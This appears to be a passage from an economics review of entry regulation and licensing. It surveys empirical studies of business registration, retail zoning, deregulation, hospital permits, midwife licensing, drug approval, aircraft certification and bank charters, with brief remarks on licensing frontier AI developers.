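Countries differ in so many ways that no list of controls can cover them all. *Regulation of Entry and the Distortion of Industrial Organization* (Fisman and Sarria Allende, 2010) avoids part of this problem by comparing industries within each country. Paperwork that costs a few thousand dollars won't deter anyone from building an oil refinery, but it may deter someone from opening a small machine shop. If entry rules keep firms out, they should do so mainly in industries that are otherwise easy to enter.

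They identified these industries by how often firms entered and left them in the United States, and took the cost of entry rules from the data on 85 countries. Their main comparison of industries covered 36 countries. They illustrate the results with Singapore, where entry was fairly cheap, and Peru, where it was fairly expensive. Industrial machinery, which is easy to enter, normally has many more firms than paper manufacturing. This gap was about 11 percent narrower under Peru's rules than under Singapore's, and the gap in average firm size was about 5 percent narrower. Costly rules went with fewer and larger firms in the industries where entry should have been easy.

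For the same change in rules, profit margins in those industries were also higher relative to margins in other industries, by about 0.4 percentage points. This is consistent with the earlier failure to find higher profits in heavily regulated countries, because the comparison shows only that easily entered industries did better than other industries in the same country. In the raw figures for richer countries, average margins were lower where entry cost more.

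Entry rules also affected how industries grew. When demand increased, mostly new firms responded in countries where entry was cheap, while existing firms expanded where it was expensive. Total growth was about the same. Employment rules did not have these effects, which suggests that the cause was the cost of entry rather than a general tendency to regulate.

Fisman and Sarria Allende think their results fit capture better than the public interest theory, partly because they found no benefits to weigh against the loss of competition. But they did not study who obtained the rules, and firms can profit from rules they never asked for. Their measure of regulation also dates from 1999, nine years after their main industry data. They tried to rule out reverse causation by predicting entry costs from countries' legal traditions and political systems, and got similar results, though they accept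 that a political system may affect industry in other ways.

The conclusion in these studies that entry rules do harm depends on the assumption that fewer firms and higher margins reduce welfare, which can be false where entry is excessive. Their data cannot test this assumption because they don't show what the firms kept out by the rules would have cost to set up or how much customers would have valued them.

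A similar study by Leora Klapper, Luc Laeven and Raghuram Rajan, published in 2006, used records of European companies and so could observe new firms directly. Countries with costly entry rules had fewer new firms, especially in industries that normally attract many. New firms in those industries were larger, and established firms grew more slowly. Protected firms thus seem to have become less vigorous, which suggests that entry rules do not benefit incumbents in every way.

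### Declining entry in the United States

New firms have made up a shrinking share of American businesses since about 1980, and economists have disagreed about whether regulation is responsible. To investigate, Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used software to count words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and to estimate which industries each rule affected. If regulation were responsible, the decline should have been steepest in the industries with the most rules. In their 2018 article, they reported that federal regulation had little or no effect.

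In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon asked whether firms still entered the industries where investors expected high profits. They found that firms did so until the late 1990s, after which the relationship disappeared. They attributed this to regulation and lobbying, and concluded that changes in technology could not explain it. Regulation, they found, reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, particularly in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

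These findings can be reconciled because a rule that hurts small firms and helps large ones may leave an industry's total activity much the same, so a study of the total can miss the effect. A count of federal rules also omits state licensing and gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that costs millions. Neither study could show why a rule existed. Lobbying may lead to rules that exclude small firms, but industries that face more rules also have more reason to lobby.

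The smallest firms may not bear the heaviest regulatory burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, estimates how much employers spent on staff to handle regulatory compliance. As a share of wages, this spending was highest in workplaces with around 500 employees. Small firms are exempt from many rules. A growing company might therefore face its greatest disadvantage when it becomes large enough to challenge the leaders.

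### Registration and safety licenses

Almost none of the procedures in the 85 countries concerned safety. Countries required 10.5 procedures on average, of which Djankov and colleagues classified about 0.3 as concerning health and safety and 0.1 as environmental. Most of the rest were paperwork such as registrations, notarized documents and tax forms. Because the standard firm was exempt from rules specific to its industry, the count excluded drug approvals, aircraft certificates and banking licenses, and would also have excluded a license for frontier AI developers.

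It is therefore unsurprising that countries with more procedures had no less pollution. The evidence is strong against the idea that general business registration protects the public, but only weak against safety licensing. It also shows that governments impose useless entry rules on a large scale, and that less accountable governments impose more of them. Anyone who proposes a new license has some reason to explain why it would turn out differently.

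Peltzman makes a similar distinction in remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He says that capture seems to fit trucking and occupational licensing, but that the health, safety and environmental rules that spread from the 1970s are harder to explain that way. Law and Kim's results suggest that occupational licensing may itself be mixed, with capture explaining the licensing of barbers better than that of physicians.

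### The end of Doing Business

In 2003 the World Bank, which had paid for the data on 85 countries, began publishing similar figures every year in a report called *Doing Business*, and it later used them to rank countries. This gave governments that wanted a better rank a reason to simplify the steps for the imaginary standard firm, whether or not real firms found it easier to open.

Critics also doubted that fewer steps were always better. Benito Arruñada, who asked in a paper whether *Doing Business* was "damaging business," argued that the rankings counted the cost of registration and ignored its value. A reliable register tells lenders and customers who owns a company and who may sign contracts for it, which saves them trouble later.

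The World Bank closed *Doing Business* in September 2021 after investigations found irregularities in the data. Staff had altered China's figures in the 2018 edition, which ranked the country 78th instead of 85th. The investigations also found improper changes to the figures for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. An outside law firm reported that the Bank's leaders had pressured staff to change China's figures.

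The manipulation does not affect the original study or Fisman and Sarria Allende's, because both used figures for 1999, before the ranking existed. Research that relies on the later editions is less reliable, especially if it treats a change in a country's score as a real reform. The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It assesses the quality of rules and public services as well as their speed, and it surveys firms and asks experts about the law.

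## Reforms that lifted or raised entry barriers

The comparison of 85 countries could not separate the effects of entry rules from those of other national differences, such as water quality. Researchers can avoid most such problems by studying a rule that changed in some places before others.

Suppose one town simplifies registration and goes from 100 new firms a month to 115, while a neighboring town keeps its old rules and goes from 80 to 88. The second town grew by 10 percent without any reform, so the first would probably have reached 110 anyway, and the reform added about 5 firms a month. Lasting differences between the towns, such as their water supply, don't distort the estimate because it compares each town with its own past, and a national boom doesn't because it affects both towns. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It fails if something else changed in the first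 town at the same time, or if officials chose that town because they expected it to grow.

### Simpler registration in Mexico and Portugal

In 2002 Mexico's federal government began helping municipalities open offices where small firms could get an operating license within two days. Portugal began opening one-stop shops in 2005. They replaced 11 procedures and 20 forms with a single visit and cut the cost of registration from almost €2,000 to €360. Neither government could open all its offices at once, so economists could compare places that had an office with places that did not yet have one. *Entry regulation and business start-ups* (Kaplan, Piedra and Seira, 2011) studied Mexico, and *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (Branstetter, Lima and colleagues) studied Portugal.

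| | Mexico | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to register, before and after | About 30 days; at most 2 days | 54–78 days; about an hour |
| Increase in new firms per month | About 5% in eligible industries | About 17% |
| How long the increase lasted | About 15 months | No sign of fading, but the data end in 2008 |
| Larger new firms | No increase in firms with more than 10 employees | No clear increase in firms with more than 5 employees |

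In Mexico, firms in low-risk trades such as furniture making and video rental could use the new offices, while bars and hospitals could not. Kaplan and colleagues compared the two groups within each municipality, before and after its office opened. Start-ups rose by 5 percent, or two or three firms a month in the average municipality. Existing firms did not hire more people. A local boom would probably have increased their hiring too, so this is a reason to think the offices caused the rise in start-ups.

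The main reason to doubt the comparison is that municipalities volunteered for the program. But politics seems to have mattered more than economics in deciding which joined first. More than 70 percent of those that joined in the first three years had a mayor from the president's party, although that party governed only about a quarter of all municipalities.

The short burst of registrations could have come from businesses that had been operating illegally, in which case there was little real entry. Kaplan and colleagues could not tell, because they observed a firm only after it had an employee registered for social security. They found that the government had greatly overstated the program's effect. It took credit for all 75,168 firms that had registered through the program by July 2006, but their estimate implies that the program caused only about 4,000 new registrations.

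*License to Sell* (Bruhn 2011) used household surveys to study the same program and found that the new owners had previously worked for wages. People who already ran unregistered businesses were no more likely to register than before. Bruhn also estimated an increase of 5 percent, but in the total number of registered businesses, which is far larger than the number that open each month. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that Bruhn's estimate implies 16 to 28 times as many new firms as theirs. Extended to mid-2006, it would exceed the total number of firms that registered through the program. They suspect that the surveys counted informal stalls as registered businesses, and that many of the owners had lost their jobs when a slowdown in the United States hit the municipalities that joined early. The surveys include one-person businesses that social security records omit, but Kaplan and colleagues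 think these explain only a small part of the gap.

Neither study shows how much Mexico as a whole gained. Bruhn found that incumbents' profits fell by 3.2 percent and prices by 0.6 percent. The fall in profits is consistent with business stealing, although Kaplan and colleagues think changes this large must have come from the slowdown. They estimate that the program's benefits were almost six times its cost. However, this estimate counts everything a new firm produces as a gain, even if its customers came from existing firms. It also counts only one month of each firm's output, which understates the benefits. In a 2002 Mexican survey, about half of small-business owners said their main obstacle was strong competition or a lack of customers, and only 1 percent named the authorities.

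In Portugal, the extra firms were mostly in farming, construction and retail, and high-technology industries saw no clear increase. Branstetter and colleagues estimate that the reform produced about 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs nationwide in two years. They found no unusual rise in start-ups in the ten months before a one-stop shop opened, which suggests that the results don't simply reflect officials choosing counties that were already growing faster.

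The reform also lowered the share of new firms that survived two years by about 4 percentage points, from 83 percent. The drop looks small because most of these firms would have opened without the reform. If those firms survived as often as before, only about 55 percent of the additional ones lasted two years. This estimate is rough, because the true overall drop could easily be 2 points or 6.

A lower survival rate isn't necessarily a drawback of the reform, because people find out whether they can run a business partly by trying, and cheap registration lets more of them try. But the old rules had mainly deterred people with modest plans, while founders of firms likely to grow had put up with the delay and fees. VoxEU's *Prometheus unbound?* warned economists against overselling reforms like this one.

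Portugal's notaries resisted the program, and in 2007 their association threatened to take it to court. Founders had previously needed a formal public deed, so part of what they spent to enter a market had gone to notaries. Someone applying the theories of capture discussed earlier, which focus on officials and competing firms, could easily overlook a group like this.

Mexico's program excluded industries that posed health or environmental risks, and Portugal's excluded those that needed special permits, so these results, like the comparison of 85 countries, provide little evidence about safety licenses.

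### French zoning boards

France raised entry barriers with a law of December 1973 known as the Loi Royer. It required a local board's approval to open a shop with more than 1,500 square meters of sales area, or more than 1,000 in towns of fewer than 40,000 people. The law's declared aim was to protect small shopkeepers from large chains. Of the 20 board members, nine represented shopkeepers and craftsmen, nine were local politicians, and two represented consumers. Between 1975 and 1998, the boards approved about 40 percent of applications.

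Bertrand and Kramarz, in *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?*, compared employment in France's 95 départements as their boards approved more or fewer stores. A simple count of refusals can mislead, because a chain may not apply where it expects to lose, or may apply several times for the same store. Bertrand and Kramarz therefore also used each département's past election results to predict how much floor space its board would approve, and checked whether retail employment followed the prediction. Election results could predict approvals because right-wing parties, which the self-employed supported, tended to oppose new stores, and politicians often held the deciding votes on the boards.

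This method works only if the votes affected retail jobs solely through the boards. Local politicians in France had little control over other policies. The predicted approvals were also unrelated to employment in hotels and restaurants, which the law didn't cover.

A 10 percent increase in approved floor space raised retail employment by about 1 percent. The total number of jobs lost depends on how many stores would have opened without the law, which is unknown. Under the cautious assumption that one more store would have opened in each town where the boards had rejected the latest applicants, food retail employment would have been 3 percent higher. If every rejected application had led to a store opening, retail employment would have been 15 percent higher.

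The law was meant to protect small shops from large ones, but it may have benefited large chains that were already in business by protecting them from each other. Where boards approved fewer food stores, the biggest chains had a larger share of the market and prices were higher. Raising a département's approval rate from a fairly strict 30 percent to a fairly lenient 50 percent would be expected to lower food prices by about 1 percent and raise retail employment by about 7 percent. An applicant was about 5 percent less likely to get approval if its brand differed from that of a store the board had already approved in the same city. Representatives of local supermarkets also sat on the boards.

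These results don't prove that the law was a mistake. A new supermarket may take most of its sales from existing shops, and its workers could have produced something elsewhere, so the jobs are not entirely a gain. Someone who cares about town centers and shopkeepers' livelihoods might willingly pay 1 percent more for food. But a government that wanted only to prevent duplication would have no reason to let shopkeepers vote on whether their own competitors could open.

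### American airlines and trucking

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. It admitted no new major carrier in the next forty years. Trucking companies needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission, and existing carriers could object that the public had no need for another. Congress removed most of these controls on airlines in 1978 and on trucking in 1980.

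Both reforms were national, so no region kept the old rules for comparison. For airlines, economists instead compared interstate flights with flights within a single state, over which the Board had no authority. In the early 1970s, fares within California and Texas were about half those on interstate routes of similar length. California's good weather and heavy traffic may explain part of the difference.

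The airlines had gained surprisingly little from this protection. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed by adding flights and serving better meals, and in the early 1970s about half their seats were empty. The existing firms duplicated one another's flights, so keeping new firms out had not prevented duplicated costs. Airline employees probably gained more than shareholders, as did passengers on quiet routes, which regulators expected the airlines to subsidize from their busy ones.

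In trucking, it is clearer who gained. Companies bought and sold their certificates, as taxi owners do with medallions, and had to write off the certificates' value after the reform. The economist Nancy Rose estimated in 1987 that unionized drivers earned about 50 percent more than other drivers under regulation, but less than 30 percent more afterward. She concluded that union members received most of the rent, which helps explain why their union fought hard to keep the controls.

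Bertrand and Kramarz cite research linking deregulation to substantial employment gains in both industries, probably because prices and unions' bargaining power fell. Railroad deregulation was followed by smaller gains, possibly because a railroad is much harder to start.

It is hard to tell how much of this the reforms caused. Air fares had been falling for years before 1978, and soon afterward fuel prices jumped and a recession began. Defenders of the old system can also point to the bankruptcies and mergers of the following years, which left some airports with one dominant airline. The government kept its separate safety rules for aircraft, and accident rates continued to fall.

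### Heart surgery in Pennsylvania

The best evidence for the other side comes from hospitals. On December 18, 1996, Pennsylvania repealed its certificate-of-need law, so hospitals no longer had to get the state's permission to start a heart bypass program. By 2003, the number of hospitals with such programs had risen from 43 to 63. New York and New Jersey kept their laws. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, used those two states to estimate how many programs would have opened in any case. They concluded that the repeal was responsible for between 10 and 16 of the 23 new programs. (Three older ones closed.)

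The new programs did not lead to more bypass operations. The number per person followed a similar trend in all three states, and within Pennsylvania, each operation at a new program was associated with about 1.7 fewer at existing programs in the same region. The figure may be above one because hospitals that faced new competition moved some patients to angioplasty, a less invasive treatment. Prices probably changed little, because Medicare, the federal insurance program for the elderly, sets its own rates and covered more than half the patients, and private insurers tended to follow those rates.

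Each new program had a high fixed setup cost of about $13 million. Prices didn't fall, and entrants took all their business from rivals. The excess-entry model would therefore predict that almost all the money spent on entry was wasted.

The repeal still brought a benefit, because it changed who performed the operations. In 1994 and 1995, patients of the worst-performing fifth of surgeons died 2.5 times as often as patients of the best fifth. Good surgeons are scarce and take years to train. Cutler and colleagues argue that when only a few hospitals could offer bypass surgery, they had little reason to compete for the best surgeons, who would have kept most of the gains. Once other hospitals could enter, the best surgeons were in greater demand.

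The data support this explanation. In regions where new programs had up to a tenth of the market, the average top-tenth surgeon's share of operations rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to an ordinary surgeon's. This is a large change, because the average top surgeon did only about 5 percent of a region's operations.

Cutler and colleagues estimated that the lives saved were worth about as much as the new programs cost, so the repeal left total welfare roughly unchanged. They did not count some other benefits, such as fewer complications and lower administrative costs, so welfare may have risen modestly. But the shift toward the best surgeons weakened once new programs had more than 10 or 20 percent of a region's market. The last programs to open may therefore have added costs without saving many lives. If so, a looser cap could have been better than either the old law or free entry, provided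 the state knew where to set it.

Permits could also be worth keeping if hospitals used the profits from heart surgery to treat poor patients. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, covered 15 percent of admissions at hospitals with existing programs and 10 percent at hospitals that later entered. The hospitals with existing programs lost money in much of the late 1990s but had recovered by 2002, and Cutler and colleagues found no significant effect of entry on their profits.

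### Licenses for workers

Kleiner and Soltas found that workers bear 70 percent of the surplus lost because of occupational licensing and customers 30 percent. Licensed workers earn more and work longer hours, but there are fewer of them, and their higher pay doesn't make up for the cost of the training they need. This does not rule out capture, because people who were already in the occupation when the license was introduced may have avoided the training and still received the higher pay.

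These estimates rest on differences in what states license, so they are weaker evidence about causes than a study of a reform would be. Early midwife laws provide a better test of whether licensing can protect the public, because American states and cities began to require licenses at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences in timing to estimate that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 percent. In 1915, about 600 American women died for every 100,000 births, so such a reduction would have saved between 40 and 50 of them. Since midwives attended only some births, the effect on their own patients was presumably larger, unless the laws mainly led women to choose physicians.

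Infant deaths may also have fallen modestly. In an earlier version of the study, which NBER's *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality* summarizes, this possible reduction was among nonwhite infants. The main doubt is that places that licensed midwives may also have been improving maternal care in other ways. Programs for mothers and infants spread quickly in the 1920s, and a city that adopted one reform might well have adopted others.

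Licensing can also make entry easier if the law previously barred people from an occupation or left their legal status unclear. Kiser (2024) studied American states that began to license midwives who were not nurses, using birth records from 1989 to 2021. Home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, especially among college-educated mothers and those with low-risk pregnancies. Kiser found little evidence of an effect on the health of mothers or infants. Serious harm is rare in low-risk births, so a small effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

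### Industries with only a few firms

The value of these barriers depended largely on what an applicant had to prove. French supermarkets had to win over a board that included their competitors, and American truckers had to show that the public needed another carrier. Both barriers probably raised prices, and studies of them found no gain in safety. Midwives had to meet a standard, and fewer mothers died. Pennsylvania granted permits for heart surgery programs based on whether a program was needed rather than whether its surgeons were good, and patients did better after the state abolished the permits.

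Most of the evidence comes from trades with many small firms, so it is hard to apply to an industry with only a few, where one more competitor matters much more. Bypass surgery comes closest to such an industry. Johnstown and Altoona each went from one program to two, and the Wilkes-Barre and Scranton area went from two to five. But because insurers paid fixed rates, these hospitals could hardly compete on price, so their experience can't show how another competitor would affect prices elsewhere.

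If a country introduced a license for an industry with five or ten firms, economists would have no comparison group, because all the firms would need the license from the same day. If one then closed, it would be hard to tell whether the license was responsible. The effect on safety could be even harder to measure. Researchers could detect the benefits of licensing midwives because thousands of American women died in childbirth every year. A license that prevented one disaster every fifty years might be well worth its cost, but decades of records could show no difference.

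## Case histories of licensing for safety: drugs, aircraft and banks

Most of the reforms described so far left safety licenses alone. People who want to license AI developers often point to drugs and aircraft, where a company needs the government's permission because one bad product can kill hundreds of people. Anthropic, for example, has cited the Federal Aviation Administration as a precedent. Banking is similar, since one bank's failure can start a panic. All three kinds of license have existed for decades, so there is a record of who entered, who got hurt and who influenced the regulator.

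### Proof that a drug works

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe. Under the original law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within sixty days, and almost nobody supervised tests on patients before the drug went on sale. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, exposed this lack of supervision. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market because she thought the tests were inadequate. But according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), physicians had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients. Ten women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to deformed babies.

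Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked. Companies also had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and the FDA's failure to object no longer counted as approval. Requiring a plan directly addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide, but requiring proof of efficacy did not, since thalidomide was an effective sedative.

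New drug applications became much longer. Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for an expectorant in 1948 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968. The FDA took an average of 7 months to approve a new drug in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures that Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas collected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Companies introduced 233 drugs with new active compounds in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971.

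In 1973, Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this decline the law had caused. He used the growth in demand for drugs before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives his prediction as 41 a year, compared with the 16 that appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

The law was supposed to keep out useless drugs, so Peltzman also had to find out whether the missing drugs would have worked. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had led doctors to buy useless drugs, they would have bought fewer after a few years' experience. Demand four years after a drug's introduction was about the same as at the start, so he concluded that little money had been wasted. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million by reducing the supply of drugs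 and information and another $50 million by weakening competition. The net loss was similar to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

### Objections to Peltzman's estimate

Other things changed around 1962. The easy discoveries of the 1950s may have run out, thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and advances in toxicology would have made testing more expensive anyway. Grabowski and his coauthors tried to separate the effects of these changes from those of the law by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British babies, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

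Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the American law had multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. The law therefore did a lot to discourage new drugs, but Peltzman probably blamed it for some of the decline that had other causes.

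Peltzman's conclusion that few of the lost drugs were useless is harder to check. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales don't measure medical value, because doctors often prescribe badly. Seidman points out that a doctor can't learn much about a drug without a large controlled experiment. If doctors never discover that a drug does nothing, they will keep prescribing it, and Peltzman's method will count it as useful. Doctors did discover that some drugs didn't work, since drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective lost market share over time. But those drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before, when the law's supporters would have hoped for a smaller one.

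The effect on safety is also uncertain. Peltzman thought the law had produced no significant safety benefit by the early 1970s. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that Britain had received more new drugs than the United States and had suffered little additional harm from them. Peltzman and other critics cited the heart drug practolol as an example of what Americans were missing. But in the mid-1970s, its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain because it had damaged some patients' eyes. British reviewers had approved practolol without finding the danger, and American reviewers might have missed it too, but the delay let Americans learn from British patients. A ten-year comparison can easily miss this kind of benefit because the benefit depends on one or two bad drugs.

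The FDA was at times far more cautious than the law required, which is almost the opposite of capture. It approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff members told Seidman that the main reason was one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency removed some of the obstacles to approval after critics complained.

### Small firms and early entrants

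The burden fell mostly on small companies. Again using Britain for comparison, Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that FDA regulation had a devastating effect on the research productivity of small American drug companies. The largest companies lost a little productivity but apparently gained overall, because they faced less competition. Stigler would have expected this result, but Congress passed the 1962 law during a public scandal, and the large companies' gains don't show that they sought it.

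Large companies also get their drugs approved faster. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted since 1979, including some that the FDA had not approved. They collected data on companies' lobbying budgets and found no consistent evidence that political influence sped up approval. Two other causes explained up to 70 percent of the large companies' advantage: the FDA knew them from previous applications, and their drugs were more often among the first for a disease. This fits the earlier model of protection without capture. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that familiarity can help even a company with a slightly worse safety record than average, which suggests that a newcomer can't remove its disadvantage just by being careful.

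The first drug for a disease has an advantage because patients press the FDA hardest for approval when they have no treatment. AIDS patients campaigned hard until the agency approved AZT in 1987, and later AIDS drugs generally took longer to approve even though some were arguably better. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) found the same pattern among 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. A drug that arrived one standard deviation later than average, on a logarithmic scale, waited about 3.6 months longer. The delay varied with the disease and not the company, which points to patient pressure rather than capture.

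A slow regulator can protect incumbents without favoring anyone. Generic drugs are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, so doctors already know their effects, and keeping another manufacturer out does little for safety. Yet by 2015 the median wait for approval had reached 42 months. According to FDA figures quoted by Mulligan, the generic price was 6 percent below that of the original drug with one generic manufacturer, 48 percent below with two, and 56 percent below with three. Delaying the second manufacturer therefore cost patients far more than delaying the third.

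In 2017 the FDA began prioritizing drugs with few manufacturers, and generic approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month. Retail drug prices had risen 3.7 percent relative to inflation over the previous two years, but fell 1.5 percent relative to inflation over the next two. Faster approval probably contributed to the fall, though changes in public insurance may also have affected prices.

Several writers, including Carpenter and Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), have asked whether drug approval could guide AI regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider approval regulation for frontier models but recommends several preparatory steps first. A government could easily require companies to prove that a model is safe before they sell it, but that proof is harder to produce for a model than for a drug. A drug remains the same compound after approval, and any harm it does is mostly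 to the people who take it, so researchers can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. A developer may change a model after release, a user may use it to harm other people, and no trial can measure how often it will cause a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### Aircraft that the manufacturer helps to certify

Regulators and companies sometimes achieve more by working closely together. Since 2012, senior FDA officials have given extra guidance to companies developing promising drugs for serious conditions. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think tank commentary, cites a study that found the program brought drugs to market sooner without making them less safe. In aviation, regulators go further and let the manufacturer do part of the regulators' work.

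An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone in the government, and the FAA would need many more engineers to replace them. But the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers.

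Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large airliners. Certification is probably not the main reason, since developing an airliner costs billions of dollars with or without it. But the certification rules favor existing manufacturers, which can have an old certificate amended instead of applying for a new one. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth variation on that design, in March 2017. An amended design can qualify for exceptions from some of the latest standards. A newcomer has no old certificate to amend, so the rules work much like the grandfather clauses described earlier.

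The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than twenty times on a Lion Air flight while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

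Two official inquiries reached different conclusions about the regulator. In the first, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating and received about 600,000 pages of records. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA," which it attributes to regulatory capture. The most direct evidence of capture, as summarized in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

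The Transportation Department inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), was more restrained. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the arrangements at Boeing didn't ensure that the employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough. The House report treats the aircraft's compliance with the rules as proof that the rules were inadequate.

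Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture would mean that Boeing deliberately moved the FAA away from the public interest, and overruling experts at the company's request comes close to that. Much of the failure, however, happened because the FAA didn't know what it was approving. According to an earlier report by the House committee, quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing avoided closer scrutiny and additional pilot training by not classifying MCAS as critical to safety. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Deceiving a regulator is different from controlling it, but delegation increases the risk of both because the regulator depends on the company's own staff for information.

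Either way, the failure weakened a safety check and did nothing to keep out rivals. Boeing had only one major rival, yet JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model led the company to cut costs. A license that leaves two firms in a market may therefore not stop them from racing each other.

The FAA's penalties also illustrate the earlier point that a regulator can't credibly threaten a firm it can't replace. The FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair company that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, after finding years of missing records and no proof of adequate equipment. It grounded the MAX for twenty months and took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, but let the company keep its broader authority to do certification work on the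 government's behalf. Airlines could easily find another repair shop, whereas closing Boeing would have left them with one major supplier.

None of this shows that delegation is worse than the alternatives. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was relying heavily on manufacturers' employees. Better technology and the airlines' own fear of accidents explain some of the improvement.

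### Bank charters

A bank needs a charter from a state or the federal government. After thousands of American banks failed in the Depression, Congress made it harder to open new ones. The Banking Act of 1935 required federal officials to consider four things before insuring a new bank's deposits: whether it had enough capital, whether its managers were competent, whether it was likely to make a profit, and whether the community needed it. The law combined a safety standard with a test of need like the one for hospitals.

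In 1965, Peltzman estimated that these controls had cut the number of new banks by about half. Existing banks benefited, and there is some evidence that they worked to preserve this kind of protection. Many states also restricted branch openings, which sheltered small local banks from larger ones. In 1999, Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found that states where small banks were stronger took longer to lift these restrictions.

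Deposit insurance encouraged banks to gamble, especially since risky banks then paid the same premium as cautious ones, yet for decades few banks failed. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that limits on competition had made charters too valuable to risk, in line with the license-value condition. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks made riskier investments and funded less of them with their owners' money.

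Keeley couldn't observe the value of a charter directly, so he used the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value. A high ratio suggests that investors expect the bank to earn unusual profits. Banks with high ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so the depositors with the most to lose apparently considered them safer. The ratios also tended to fall when states let banks expand into one another's territory.

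This is some of the best evidence that rents can make license holders more careful, but a well-run bank may be both valuable and safe without one causing the other. The early 1980s also brought very high interest rates, and falling oil and farm prices then ruined many borrowers. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results. Strahan and Jith Jayaratne found that banks' loan losses fell after states lifted their limits on branches, probably because better banks took business from worse ones, much as the best surgeons did in Pennsylvania.

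Competition may also make a bank's borrowers safer. In 2005, John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out that banks with little competition charge more for loans, and that high interest gives borrowers more reason to take risks. More borrowers then default, and those losses can outweigh the benefit of the bank's own caution.

International comparisons give little evidence that restricting entry makes banks safer. In 2004, James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine compared bank regulation in 107 countries and found that those limiting the entry of foreign banks tended to have more banking crises. Something else about those countries may have caused the crises. The finding is also stronger evidence against excluding foreign banks than against requiring every bank to have capital and honest managers.

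### The missing comparison

Grabowski and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would compare the United States with and without the 1962 drug law. Britain was the closest substitute, but it began reviewing drug safety in 1963. American companies also sold drugs in Britain, and British companies developed drugs for the American market, so the American law probably affected both countries. Treating the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation would have made the law's estimated effect too small. There is even less to compare in aviation, because no major country lets airlines fly uncertified airliners.

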